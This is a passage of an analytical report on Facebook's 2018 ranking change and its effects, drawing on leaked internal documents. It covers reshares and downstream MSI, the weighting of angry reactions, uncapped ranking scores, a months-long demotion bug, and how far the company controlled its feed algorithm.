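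A Facebook research memo from November 2018, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", found that the more negative comments a post linking to BuzzFeed drew, the more clicks the link got. The author also looked at 13 other popular publishers and found the same pattern well beyond BuzzFeed. Haugen's lawyers quoted this finding in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reproduces in part. The finding only partly supports Peretti, because a link that many people open will collect more comments of every kind, and Metz's account doesn't indicate that the author ran an experiment. The pattern might also have existed in 2017, before MSI. The author predicted that some publishers would "do the right thing" and others would take the more profitable path at their audience's expense.

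In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm change. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly but that "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

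Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks, so outside data are useful. For a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted, Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender examined the official pages of the main Polish parties. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. This fits the complaint that the ranking change rewarded negative posts. The parties' own behaviour fits it less well, because Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Batorski's data cover only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting went on elsewhere. A Facebook spokeswoman, Dani Lever, also correctly said that reactions and comments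 don't show how many people saw a post, but Facebook does not publish the figures that would.

American data are also inconclusive. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages. The study found that total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although Democrats posted more often. The shift started towards the end of 2018, most of a year after the launch, and the researchers say they cannot identify its cause without access to the algorithm.

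Together, the complaints and the data make it likely that the 2018 ranking rewarded negative posts more than the old one had. It is much less clear how far publishers and parties changed what they wrote in response. Facebook's own data scientists were fairly sure that the ranking had harmed some public content. One team wrote that their approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news".

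### Reshares and the term called downstream MSI

The data scientists came to blame reshares in particular. When the newspaper posts its parking article, its followers see the original. If Tom, a follower, reshares it, his friends see it at reshare depth one. If his friend Ruth reshares Tom's post, her friends see it at depth two, and many of them neither follow the newspaper nor know Tom. Facebook staff called a post a "deep reshare" when the viewer was not a friend or follower of the original poster.

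Researchers noted in internal memos that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook's Own Research* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported a leaked study of the question, and Social Media Today quotes its main figures. Of all views of misinformation, 38% of those for links and 65% of those for photos came after two or more reshares, compared with about 20% of views of content from Facebook Pages, the accounts of businesses and public figures. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the link between misinformation and resharing, because Pages have followers who see their posts directly, so true photos from ordinary users would be a fairer baseline. Even so, cutting the reach of deep reshares would affect most views of false photos without anyone having to decide which photos are false.

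The ranking change made deep reshares more valuable through a term called downstream MSI. This term raised a post in Ruth's feed if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along the chain. An ordinary term in a ranking formula depends on what Ruth herself is likely to do with a post. In the version of Ruth's feed where a comment has a weight of 3, the photo leads the article by 0.41 to 0.38. The article moves ahead by 0.58 to 0.43 if the downstream term adds 0.20 for the article, which Ruth's friends may well share with a remark that starts another argument, and 0.02 for the photo, which few people will pass on. Ruth is no more interested in the article than before, but she sees it first because of what other people may do if it reaches them through her.

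In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares. He wrote that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them, and that political operatives and publishers said they relied more on negativity because of "recent algorithmic changes that favor reshares". The team later focused on the downstream term. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

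*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the released Facebook files, describes a plan for a further test. It gives no year but describes the civic and health change as already launched. The test would compare three measures: a speed limit on posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares, a demotion for reshares at depth two or more, and removal of the downstream term for all content. Each measure would apply to 1% of users in most of the countries Facebook considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the United States, and another 1% would serve as a control group. The test was to last a month and measure inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content" as well as MSI and sessions (visits to the app).

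The paper called for measures that ignore what a post says because Facebook's classifiers and fact-checkers missed so much in those countries. According to the paper, the civic classifier did "not have high coverage" in many of them. This was a weakness of the spring 2020 launch, which applied only to posts that a classifier had marked as civic or health-related. A Burmese or Amharic post that the classifier missed would keep its downstream points unless Facebook had made a separate change for that country.

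The document is a plan, so it contains no results. According to it, all three measures already had "proven effects" on misinformation, and two also had proven effects on inflammatory content. When a colleague asked whether the evidence on depth came only from the United States, someone replied that Facebook had already launched depth demotions in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen them reduce inflammatory content. They added that the new experiment would provide firmer data. The released file on the "Max Reshare Depth Experiment" does report results. Cameron and colleagues describe it as concerning how reshares count towards MSI, but their summary gives no figures.

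Firmer evidence came from an experiment that university researchers ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. Among consenting users whose feeds contained no reshares, views of content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but views of political news fell even more, by over half, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). Polarisation did not change significantly. Removing all reshares is a much blunter measure than deleting one term from a formula, but the results support the staff's belief that reshares carried a good deal of the bad material.

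### Zuckerberg's decision in April 2020

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg in April 2020 on several proposals. One was to remove the downstream boost for more than just civic and health posts, and in more than the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. She later told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

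This is one employee's account of a meeting, but it is a strong one of its kind because Stepanov attended and was writing to people who would have to act on what she told them. Neither Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, nor the spokesman Andy Stone disputed her account in the replies that Hagey and Horwitz printed. Haugen put the matter more starkly to the Senate, saying that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI", as Good Morning America reported. According to the memo, he would allow the change if it reduced MSI only slightly.

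According to the 2019 look-back, the ranking team had concluded early that year that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that better ranking of public content would do more. A year later the chief executive was still making a safety measure conditional on its effect on MSI. He may have valued MSI for other reasons, such as keeping friends talking to one another. Or the company may have kept defending the metric after its own ranking staff had begun to doubt its use for growth. Stepanov's memo, as reported, doesn't show which explanation is right.

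Facebook did adjust the measure itself. Staff planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments from around October 2020, and to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero at the same time. In August 2021, almost a year and a half after the meeting, the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The integrity team had made much the same argument since at least 2019.

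Haugen told congressional investigators in December 2021 that Facebook would keep leading people towards extreme content as long as MSI and downstream MSI were core parts of the ranking (January 6th Committee, *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen*, 2021). She said she knew of no significant changes, but she had left the company seven months earlier. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes several later changes that lowered the priority of news and civic posts. These changes show that Facebook could reduce the reach of political content, although they affected calm reporting as well as quarrels.

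### Facebook's defence

Stone told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had grown for decades before Facebook existed. Lever added that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, and it isn't. The 2020 election experiments strengthened this part of the defence. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta described them as adding to evidence that key features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

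All of this may be true without contradicting the memos. Facebook's data scientists wrote that its ranking rewarded outrage and that false and toxic posts were unusually common among reshares. They did not write that the company caused the world's divisions. The election experiment on reshares is consistent with the claim about false posts. It could not test whether ranking rewarded outrage, because publishers and parties had no reason to change what they wrote in response to an experiment on some volunteers.

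Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think Facebook pushes anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads beside angry content. None of the documents suggests that the company set out to make people angry, and his argument is a reasonable reply to that charge. But it does little to answer the Stepanov memo, which concerns whether to remove a feature after staff had found that it spread false posts.

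Another spokeswoman, Lena Pietsch, said that if research had found an "exact solution" to these problems, the industry and governments would have used it long ago. The integrity team had only a partial solution, but it was supported by test results, and Facebook launched it for two categories of content. A spokesperson told Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*) that engagement with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative. The memo on content from close connections is consistent with that claim, but the benefit came from the friends, not from the points given to long arguments among strangers.

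Backstrom came closest to answering the staff. He said some people will exploit the ranking change, "like any optimization," and that the integrity team exists to find the problems and reduce them. He was conceding most of what the data scientists had claimed. A natural way to test his defence is to look at what happened to the integrity team's proposals.

### What staff could not foresee and what executives declined to fix

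Facebook predicted the intended effects and the harm to publishers well, but it did not foresee the loss of users in India. The reported documents from before the launch contain no warning that publishers and political parties would turn to outrage. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. This explanation is only partly convincing. No one could have calculated in December 2017 how negative a Polish party's posts would become. But the point values alone implied that a long quarrel would score higher than a popular photo, and an employee described the general danger in May 2018, so staff who had spent more than a month on the weights might have noticed it sooner.

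Facebook staff explained the problems with the change fairly well once they appeared. Within ten months of the launch, staff had evidence that negative comments were associated with more clicks, and by 2020 they had identified one term in the ranking formula as a cause of the spread of misinformation. They were less able to explain the fall in comments and posting in 2017, the question they had started with. The ranking of individual posts may also have become harder to explain. In one released note, an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that had helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

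Facebook could largely have corrected the harm from misinformation in reshares, since it had a measure that worked in tests and chose to apply it only in part. Nobody knows whether it could have corrected the outrage among publishers and parties. The reported tests measured false and inflammatory content over weeks, and none of them shows a party going back to positive posts. Even without the downstream term, a long comment would have been worth 30 points, so the newspaper would still have had a reason to start a quarrel under its parking article.

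Haugen told the Senate that companies have "a hundred percent control over their algorithms", but less control over what users post. Facebook certainly controlled the weights, and it got more of the interactions it counted than it would have otherwise. It was less successful at getting the friendly conversation that the points were meant to represent, and neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz report that original posting recovered.

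The outrage was therefore unplanned at first, which fits the loss-of-control reading. But from April 2020 Zuckerberg, as chief executive, chose to keep the boost for deep reshares of other content, knowing what the staff had found, which fits the owner-control reading. How harshly to judge his decision depends on how much MSI Facebook would have lost by removing the downstream term everywhere, a figure missing from the published accounts. If the loss was a fraction of a percent, he accepted a known harm for very little benefit. If it was large, he was protecting the main achievement of the 2018 change, much of which the staff were asking him to undo.

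## How Facebook changed the weight of the angry reaction

The downside of removing the downstream term did not become public, but the downside of another fix did. That fix changed how many points a post earned when someone reacted with an angry face, a single number that staff could adjust without building a new model. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, use Haugen's files to trace most of the number's history.

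### From five likes to none

In 2016 Facebook put five new reactions beside the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking counted each one as five likes. Staff reasoned that choosing a reaction took an extra step and so showed a stronger response than a like. That was a sensible guess, since platform staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarize also thought that reactions, like other responses that take effort, tend to be more valuable than likes for keeping users. In public, Facebook said only that it was weighting reactions "a little more than likes".

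Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces a message in which an employee asked colleagues before the launch whether the fivefold weight would give the News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". A staff member wrote that favouring controversial posts might also let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible."

In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of all five reactions from five points each to four. The point scale Metz describes still gave each one five points in the first half of that year, so the cut probably came in the second half.

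In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, toxic political posts, anti-vaccine content, and misinformation about politics and health. The published accounts don't give the size of the difference. Staff also wrote that year that the reaction was "being weaponized" by political figures. In April Facebook introduced a demotion for posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry faces, but the files don't make clear where the company used it or whether it worked. (Some demotions failed at the time because post scores had no upper limit.)

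The formula gave a post the same points for an angry reaction whether the post had fooled the person or the person had seen through it. Zuckerberg once told a user in a public reply that people could use the angry face to show they disliked something, but the formula counted that reaction in favor of showing more such content.

### The proposals Facebook turned down

By July 2019, staff were circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like, or to nothing. A second proposal, late that year, would have kept "love" and "sad" at four times the value of a like because they were safer. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. An employee called changing the weights an easy fix that raised "fewer policy concerns" than trying to detect toxic comments, which was technically hard.

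At the last minute, Facebook decided against expanding the measures worldwide. "The voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types," a staff member later wrote. The idea came up again later in 2019, in a debate about content that might undermine democratic norms. Someone suggested removing the angry button, but Facebook left the weights unchanged.

One employee who defended anger called it a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes might depend on posts that make people angry. These points are reasonable, but they are a better argument against a weight of zero than against a weight of one. If an angry reaction had counted the same as a like, instead of four times as much, anger at a corrupt minister would still have helped a post spread.

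The caution came from a reluctance to decide which emotions were worth more. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes this as a general habit among Facebook's engineers, who wanted the system to treat all permitted content alike and relied on the data for the rest. But counting every reaction equally, as four likes, is also a judgement about what anger is worth. The same reaction can also mean different things in different places. According to Metz, an employee noted in December 2019 that people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

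In 2020 further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to one and a half likes. In September it set "angry" to zero and, according to Merrill and Oremus, raised "love" and "sad" to two. (Metz gives the planned date as around 1 October.) The team had hesitated between zero and 0.5 for "angry", and in July it asked the communications department which figure was more "externally defendable". By then the team had already settled on a large cut, so the public relations question concerned only the choice between those two figures.

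### The missing trade-off

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one document, people were as active on Facebook as before.

Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of these improvements or say how the data scientists measured them. At about the same time, Facebook also raised the weight of two other reactions and stopped counting single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had each been worth 15 likes. If the data scientists compared users before and after all these changes, the other changes may have caused some of the improvement. A randomised test of the angry weight alone would remove this doubt, and Facebook was well equipped to run one.

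Even so, the result is believable. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that ranking by engagement on Twitter amplified anger in political tweets far more than any other emotion, and that users valued the political tweets selected this way less than those in a chronological feed. Removing posts that people react to but don't much want doesn't necessarily drive them away. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that people who saw fewer hostile partisan posts felt less angry while using the feed, with no significant effect on how often they reshared or favourited posts.

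Other fixes did reduce engagement. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to find posts that users considered "bad for the world" and demoted them. Narayanan recounts that the first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company launched a weaker one. Staff who feared that changing the angry weight would reduce engagement were therefore being reasonable, but they could have tested this by setting the weight to zero for a random 1% of users.

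The published accounts mention no such test between the warning in 2017 and the change in 2020. Facebook may have had partial evidence earlier. Cameron and colleagues list a launch note, undated in their summary, about a test that reduced the effect of angry reactions on ranking and demotions. A plan to "expand" the 2019 measures worldwide also suggests that they were already running somewhere.

One obstacle was MSI, the company's success metric, which would have fallen by four points for every angry reaction lost. Will Oremus, one of the Post's two reporters, blamed the burden of proof in tweets quoted by Poynter, a journalism institute. He wrote that the first weight was aggressive but "not indefensible", and that once it became the status quo, the integrity staff had to prove that changing it wouldn't reduce engagement.

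That describes the delay well, but the recorded reason for the 2019 refusal was a reluctance to distinguish between emotions, and a test showing no loss of engagement would not have addressed that. The lack of a trade-off makes the delay look worse for Facebook in one way, because the company left a harm in place for no commercial gain. It also makes greed a less complete explanation, because a firm that cared only about engagement would have had no reason to keep the weight once it had tested the change.

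### The dispute over the headline

The Post's headline contrasted five points for anger with one for a like, and other outlets shortened this further, as in The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that readers would think Facebook had singled out anger, when "love" got the same five points. The Post's article does say in its third paragraph that the weight applied to emoji reactions in general, but Techdirt's writer missed this on a first reading. Techdirt proposed a headline saying that Facebook had weighted new emojis much more than likes, "leading to unintended consequences".

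The criticism of the headline is fair, but Techdirt's further complaint, that the Post buried how quickly Facebook had adjusted, is much weaker. In its own rewrite, Techdirt says that Facebook cut only "angry" to four in 2018 and left the other reactions at five. Merrill and Oremus write that the cut applied to every reaction, and Metz quotes a December 2019 note confirming that the weights were still equal. Facebook first gave "angry" a different weight from the other reactions in September 2020, about three years after the warning.

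The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted. A document from 2020 gives the weekly counts: 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry faces. At the original weights they come to:

- likes: 63 billion × 1 = 63 billion points
- love: 11 billion × 5 = 55 billion points
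- angry: 0.429 billion × 5 = 2.1 billion points

Anger's share is 1.8% of the total. At a weight of one and a half it falls to 0.8%. The true shares were smaller still, because this sum leaves out the other reactions and all the comments and reshares. (Facebook ranked posts on predicted responses, but if the predictions were accurate on average, they would add up to much the same proportions.)

Cato is right about the total, but a ranking system compares one post with another in one person's feed, and angry reactions are not spread evenly over posts. In Ruth's feed, with a comment weight of 3, her cousin's kitchen photo scores 0.41 and the article about parking charges scores 0.38 before reactions are counted. Suppose there is a 2% chance that she gives the photo a "love" and a 5% chance that she gives the article an "angry".

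| Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" | Photo's score | Article's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

At the original weight, angry reactions account for about 40% of the article's score but under 2% of the points on Facebook as a whole. Cutting the weights of all reactions together narrows the gap but leaves the article on top. The photo moves ahead only when Facebook treats the two emotions differently, which it refused to do in 2019. The probabilities are invented, and if the chance of an angry reaction were smaller, the photo would move ahead sooner.

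Narayanan suggests that a post 10% more engaging than another might end up with a hundred times the reach, because each round of recommendations compounds the difference. Angry posts may also gain reach from resharing. In a study of Mexican front-page news on Facebook that Cunningham and colleagues cite, posts with many more angry reactions than usual had 21% more reshares, a stronger association than for love, sad or wow reactions. Among publishers, Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other, according to a 2019 report that Nieman Lab cites.

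The Post's best reply to the arithmetic suggesting that angry reactions were too rare to matter is that what people saw changed visibly after Facebook set their weight to zero. Unless other changes that autumn caused the whole difference, angry reactions had mattered for the same kinds of post that the data scientists identified in 2019.

Cato's last objection was that newspapers face similar incentives. It counted four headlines that might have stirred fear or outrage among the first five in a promotional box on the Post's website the day the story ran. That is a reasonable point about newspapers, but it doesn't bear on whether Facebook's weight did harm. Oremus never claimed that Facebook had set out to make people angry. He described "arbitrary initial decisions" that became entrenched while evidence of harm built up, an account closer to Techdirt's than to his own paper's headline.

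The angry reaction's weight is therefore poor evidence that Facebook had lost control of its ranking. Cho (2022), in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, writes that Facebook's designers "could barely—or did not want to—control" what they had built. "Did not want to" fits the angry reaction better, because an employee foresaw the problem, data scientists traced it to particular reactions, and the correction worked once the company made it. Still, it only partly corrected the feed. Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020, but comments still counted for much more than anything else, and Narayanan suspects that posts written to start arguments then did even better.

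### Live video

Facebook often gave new features a very high weight to get people to use them, and the extra weight it gave reactions was mild by comparison. To encourage live streaming, it multiplied the weight of live video by as much as 600. According to one internal document, this led to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos.

Live video played a large part in the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Immediately after the attack, Facebook capped the live video multiplier at 60, cutting the maximum by 90%, under its emergency "Break the Glass" measures. The company did not answer the Post's questions about the figure. The cap still left live video with a large advantage, but Facebook made the cut so quickly that the difficulty of changing a weight can't explain why it took years to change the weight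 of the angry reaction.

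## Faults that Facebook's engineers could not find or fix

Facebook cut the live video multiplier as soon as it wanted to, but other internal documents describe faults that nobody at the company had chosen and that staff could not quickly find or repair. These documents are the strongest evidence for the view that firms lost control of their ranking systems, because the harm continued even though no executive had refused a fix.

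How much a fault reveals about a firm's control over its ranking system depends on the cause. Some faults are ordinary bugs, which every large program has and engineers track down by the usual methods. Others come from neglect, when a simple check would have caught the problem but nobody had built one. A firm with either kind of fault might still be able to control its system if it took more care. More care would not be enough if the system is so complex that capable people with time and good tools still can't trace the cause.

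### Scores with no upper limit

In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that there was no limit on a post's ranking score. Merrill and Oremus report that the average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion. Halving a score usually pushes a post well down the feed, but a post with a score of a billion would stay at the top.

Suppose four posts are waiting for Ruth, and Facebook has marked two of them as false.

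| Post | Original score | Score after any demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin's kitchen photo | 300 | 300 |
| Article about parking charges | 280 | 280 |
| False post about a vaccine | 400 | 200 |
| False video with a runaway score | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 |

The vaccine post drops from second place to last. The video stays at the top, with a score more than a million times the photo's. Facebook would have to halve the video's score 22 times to get it below 300.

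"Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. ("Civic" was Facebook's word for political and social content.) Judging by the arithmetic, the employee was almost certainly right about the posts with enormous scores. Halving the score still worked for ordinary posts, so the remark is too broad if it means that all civic demotions had failed. Merrill and Oremus don't report how many views the posts with enormous scores received. There were few such posts, but one that goes to the top of every feed it enters can reach a lot of people.

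They also don't explain how a score could reach a billion. In the basic formula, a probability can't exceed one, so a post can't score more than the sum of the weights. Something must have multiplied the scores further. The multiplier of 600 for live video would raise a score of 300 to only 180,000. Two multipliers of that size would raise it to 108 million, and three to about 65 billion. Several boosts multiplied together are therefore a likely cause, although this is a guess from the numbers.

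If so, each boost may have looked reasonable to the team that added it. BloombergQuint's *How Facebook Algorithms Can Fight Over Your Feed* quotes a parting note in which a member of the integrity team wrote that "harms fester in unwatched interactions" between parts of the platform. Employees also commonly complained that nobody had a central vision of what users should experience. The note fits the runaway scores well, but "unwatched" suggests that someone could have monitored these interactions.

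The flaw was also likely to matter most for the posts Facebook most wanted to demote. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. Such posts would tend to start with high scores, and a percentage cut is least reliable when the score is very high.

Neglect seems the best explanation here. A maximum score is a simple safeguard, although engineers would have to apply it at the right step. If they capped scores at 500 before demoting the false video, the video would end up at 250, below the photo. If they capped scores afterwards, it would end up at 500 and stay on top. A cap would also weaken boosts that other teams had added on purpose, so it might have reduced engagement.

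Even without a cap, Facebook could have compared the views of demoted posts with those of similar posts it had not demoted. "Has Disaster Been Averted?", a file in Gizmodo's ranking batch, is a 2020 explainer on ways of measuring how well demotions worked overall, which Cameron and colleagues describe as relatively new. So Facebook had apparently been demoting posts for years before it had good measures of the result. According to another file, from 2021, some demotions were less accurate than they should have been, partly because the system relied on web addresses to identify posts.

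Knowing how the data scientist found the problem would help settle whether neglect or complexity was the cause. If a simple search for the highest scores revealed it, anyone could have found it earlier, and the cause was neglect. If engineers had already tried to limit scores and found that every limit broke something else, complexity would be a much more likely explanation. It would also help to know what Facebook did next, which Merrill and Oremus don't report.

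### The demotions that failed for five months

Two years later, demotions failed, and the failure took much longer to explain. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes a report that engineers shared inside the company in March 2022 about a "massive ranking failure". Haugen had left ten months earlier, so the document must have come from someone else.

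In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims. Instead, the News Feed was showing those posts to more people, and views of the accounts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks and then came back repeatedly, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

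The investigation found that Facebook had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which the company had recently promised to stop recommending because of the invasion of Ukraine. Staff classed the failure as a level-one "SEV", short for site event. Only level zero is more serious, and Facebook reserves it for emergencies such as a global outage. According to the internal documents, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

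The report put as many as half of all News Feed views at potential risk. That figure appears to count the views for which a demotion could have failed. Most posts need no demotion, so it doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful.

The 30% rise is also measured from an unpublished starting point. Suppose posts from the repeat offenders normally accounted for one view in 1,000. At the peak, they would have accounted for 1.3 in 1,000, a change few users would notice. But if two billion people each looked at 100 posts a day, the increase would add 60 million views a day.

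If a strong demotion had stopped working altogether, views would have risen by more than 30%. Switching off a demotion that halved an account's views, for example, would double them. A complete failure would raise views by only 30% if the demotion had been removing less than a quarter of them. So either the demotions failed only some of the time, which would fit an intermittent fault, or they had never reduced these accounts' reach by much.

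Meta confirmed the incident but disputed its importance. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told The Verge that the company had found "inconsistencies in downranking [demotion] on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal measures. He said the company had traced the cause to a software bug and fixed it. The bug, he said, had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics and didn't affect posts that qualified for deletion. TechHQ quotes him as saying that the article "vastly overstated what this bug was".

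In a tweet, Osborne added that only a "very small" number of posts are eligible for promotion or demotion. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, pointed out that Osborne offered no data for this. Much of Meta's reply is compatible with the internal report, since five brief surges could include one of 30%. But "long-term" is a poor standard for this kind of failure, because anyone who believed a false post in November had still been misled, even though the company's measures were back to normal by April.

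Carpenter's conclusion that Facebook was an "uncontrollable beast" goes well beyond the evidence, and his own list of unanswered questions is a better guide. The Verge's article doesn't show how many posts the fault affected, how many extra views they got, or whether the delay was reasonable for a system of this size.

Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, saw this as an ordinary bug. Massachi told The Verge that bugs are "inevitable and understandable" in a large, complex system, and that the bigger problem is that outsiders have no way to learn of them. Meta also called it a bug. That may well be an accurate description of the fault in the code, but it doesn't explain why finding it took five months.

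The fault's behaviour partly explains the delay in fixing it. Engineers looking for the cause of a new problem usually start with recent changes, but this mistake was about two years old, and something else presumably triggered it in October 2021. Faults that come and go are also hard to study, because a suspected fix seems to work whenever the problem happens to be absent. The episode gives some support to the loss-of-control reading, because a combination of changes had an effect that nobody foresaw, and for months the people responsible could not explain it or reliably correct it.

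Neglect may also have played a part. Facebook could have run an automatic check that sent test posts through the ranking system every hour to confirm that demotion lowered their scores. This might have narrowed the search by showing which demotions were failing and when. After the 2019 discovery, the company had good reason to build such a check. We don't know whether it did, but the engineers first noticed the problem from a surge of misinformation in the feed, and a working check would have alerted them before that.

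The engineers' full account of the cause would probably settle most of this. It would matter whether they corrected a single line or changed several systems that had interfered with each other. It would also matter whether a few engineers looked for the fault occasionally until February or a large team worked on it from October. Facebook did write up such failures. Cameron and colleagues list two files about an earlier SEV, which concerned political groups that Facebook was not supposed to recommend. If such a write-up had recommended better alarms and nobody built them, neglect would explain much of the later delay.

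There is no sign that Facebook left the fault in place for the sake of engagement, and The Verge found no indication of malicious intent. This case differs from the refusal to remove the downstream term, where staff had a fix and the chief executive limited its use.

### The tool that explained a post's rank

To find out why a post ranks too high, an engineer first needs a breakdown of its score. Facebook once had an internal tool called "Understand This Post's Ranking", and an employee lamented its loss in a note titled "'Understand This Post's Ranking' — How I Miss Thee!" Cameron and colleagues summarise the note in one line, which gives the tool's purpose but not when or why it disappeared.

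A tool with that name would presumably have listed the predictions, weights and demotions behind a score, much like the tables for Ruth's posts. It could show that the parking article came first because Ruth had a 6% chance of commenting and comments counted for eight points, but not why the model predicted 6%.

Even a partial explanation would have helped with both of the faults above. Anyone who looked up a post with a score of a billion would have seen at once that something was wrong. During the surge of misinformation, a breakdown of a post's score could have shown whether Facebook had applied a demotion to it. Haugen copied the note before she left in May 2021, so the tool was already gone when the surge began, unless someone had restored or replaced it.

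If Facebook dropped the tool to avoid maintaining it, the company neglected a safeguard that took little effort to keep. It may instead have dropped the tool for privacy reasons, since the tool might have let staff look into other people's feeds. The decision would support the loss-of-control reading only if Facebook made it because ranking had become too complicated to break down for a single post.

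A feature that Facebook released in March 2019 counts against that last explanation. Users could open "Why am I seeing this post?" from any post in the News Feed. *Why Am I Seeing This?* (Sethuraman, 2019) described it as the first time the company had built information about how ranking works directly into the app. Since Facebook could give users reasons for the posts they saw, it could presumably still trace scores to some extent. But a reason that satisfies a user can be much rougher than one that helps an engineer find a fault, so the feature doesn't prove that staff had what they needed.

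Another possibility is that Facebook gave its ranking engineers a better tool and closed the old one to everyone else, so that the employee lost something but the engineers did not. In *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, Newton interviewed a former integrity employee who warned that anyone at Facebook could post about anything internally, sometimes without knowing much about it. That warning applies especially to a single nostalgic note. The announcement of the tool's closure and a list of what ranking engineers used in its place would settle the question.

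Gizmodo's *Facebook ranking ‘too complex’ to be understood* quotes a September 2020 note in which an employee argued that users fail to understand the idea of demotion however Facebook frames it, and called the concept "too complex". Despite the headline, the remark is about what the public can follow and isn't evidence that engineers didn't understand the ranking system.

Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) calls its ranking system "incredibly complex, with many layers". That doesn't show a loss of control either, since airliners are also incredibly complex and their makers can usually work out why one has failed.

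### The memo on control of data

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's Ad and Business Product team wrote in a leaked memo that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data. The memo covers which of the company's systems receive a user's information and what they use it for, not how they rank content. Motherboard, a technology news site, obtained the memo and retyped it to protect a source.

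The engineers were worried about privacy law. Under European rules, a company may collect personal data only for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Facebook had once used phone numbers, which people gave it to secure their accounts, to suggest friends and help advertisers. To promise not to do this again, a company has to know everywhere a phone number can go. The engineers compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could put it back in the bottle. They wrote that they couldn't confidently make promises of this kind.

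A Facebook spokesperson told Motherboard that the memo left out the company's "extensive processes and controls" and that it was inaccurate to read the memo as proof that Facebook was breaking the law. But company representatives acknowledged that Facebook did not yet have technical control over every piece of data. They mentioned one existing control, a marker that travels with data to show that a user has opted out of its use in advertising.

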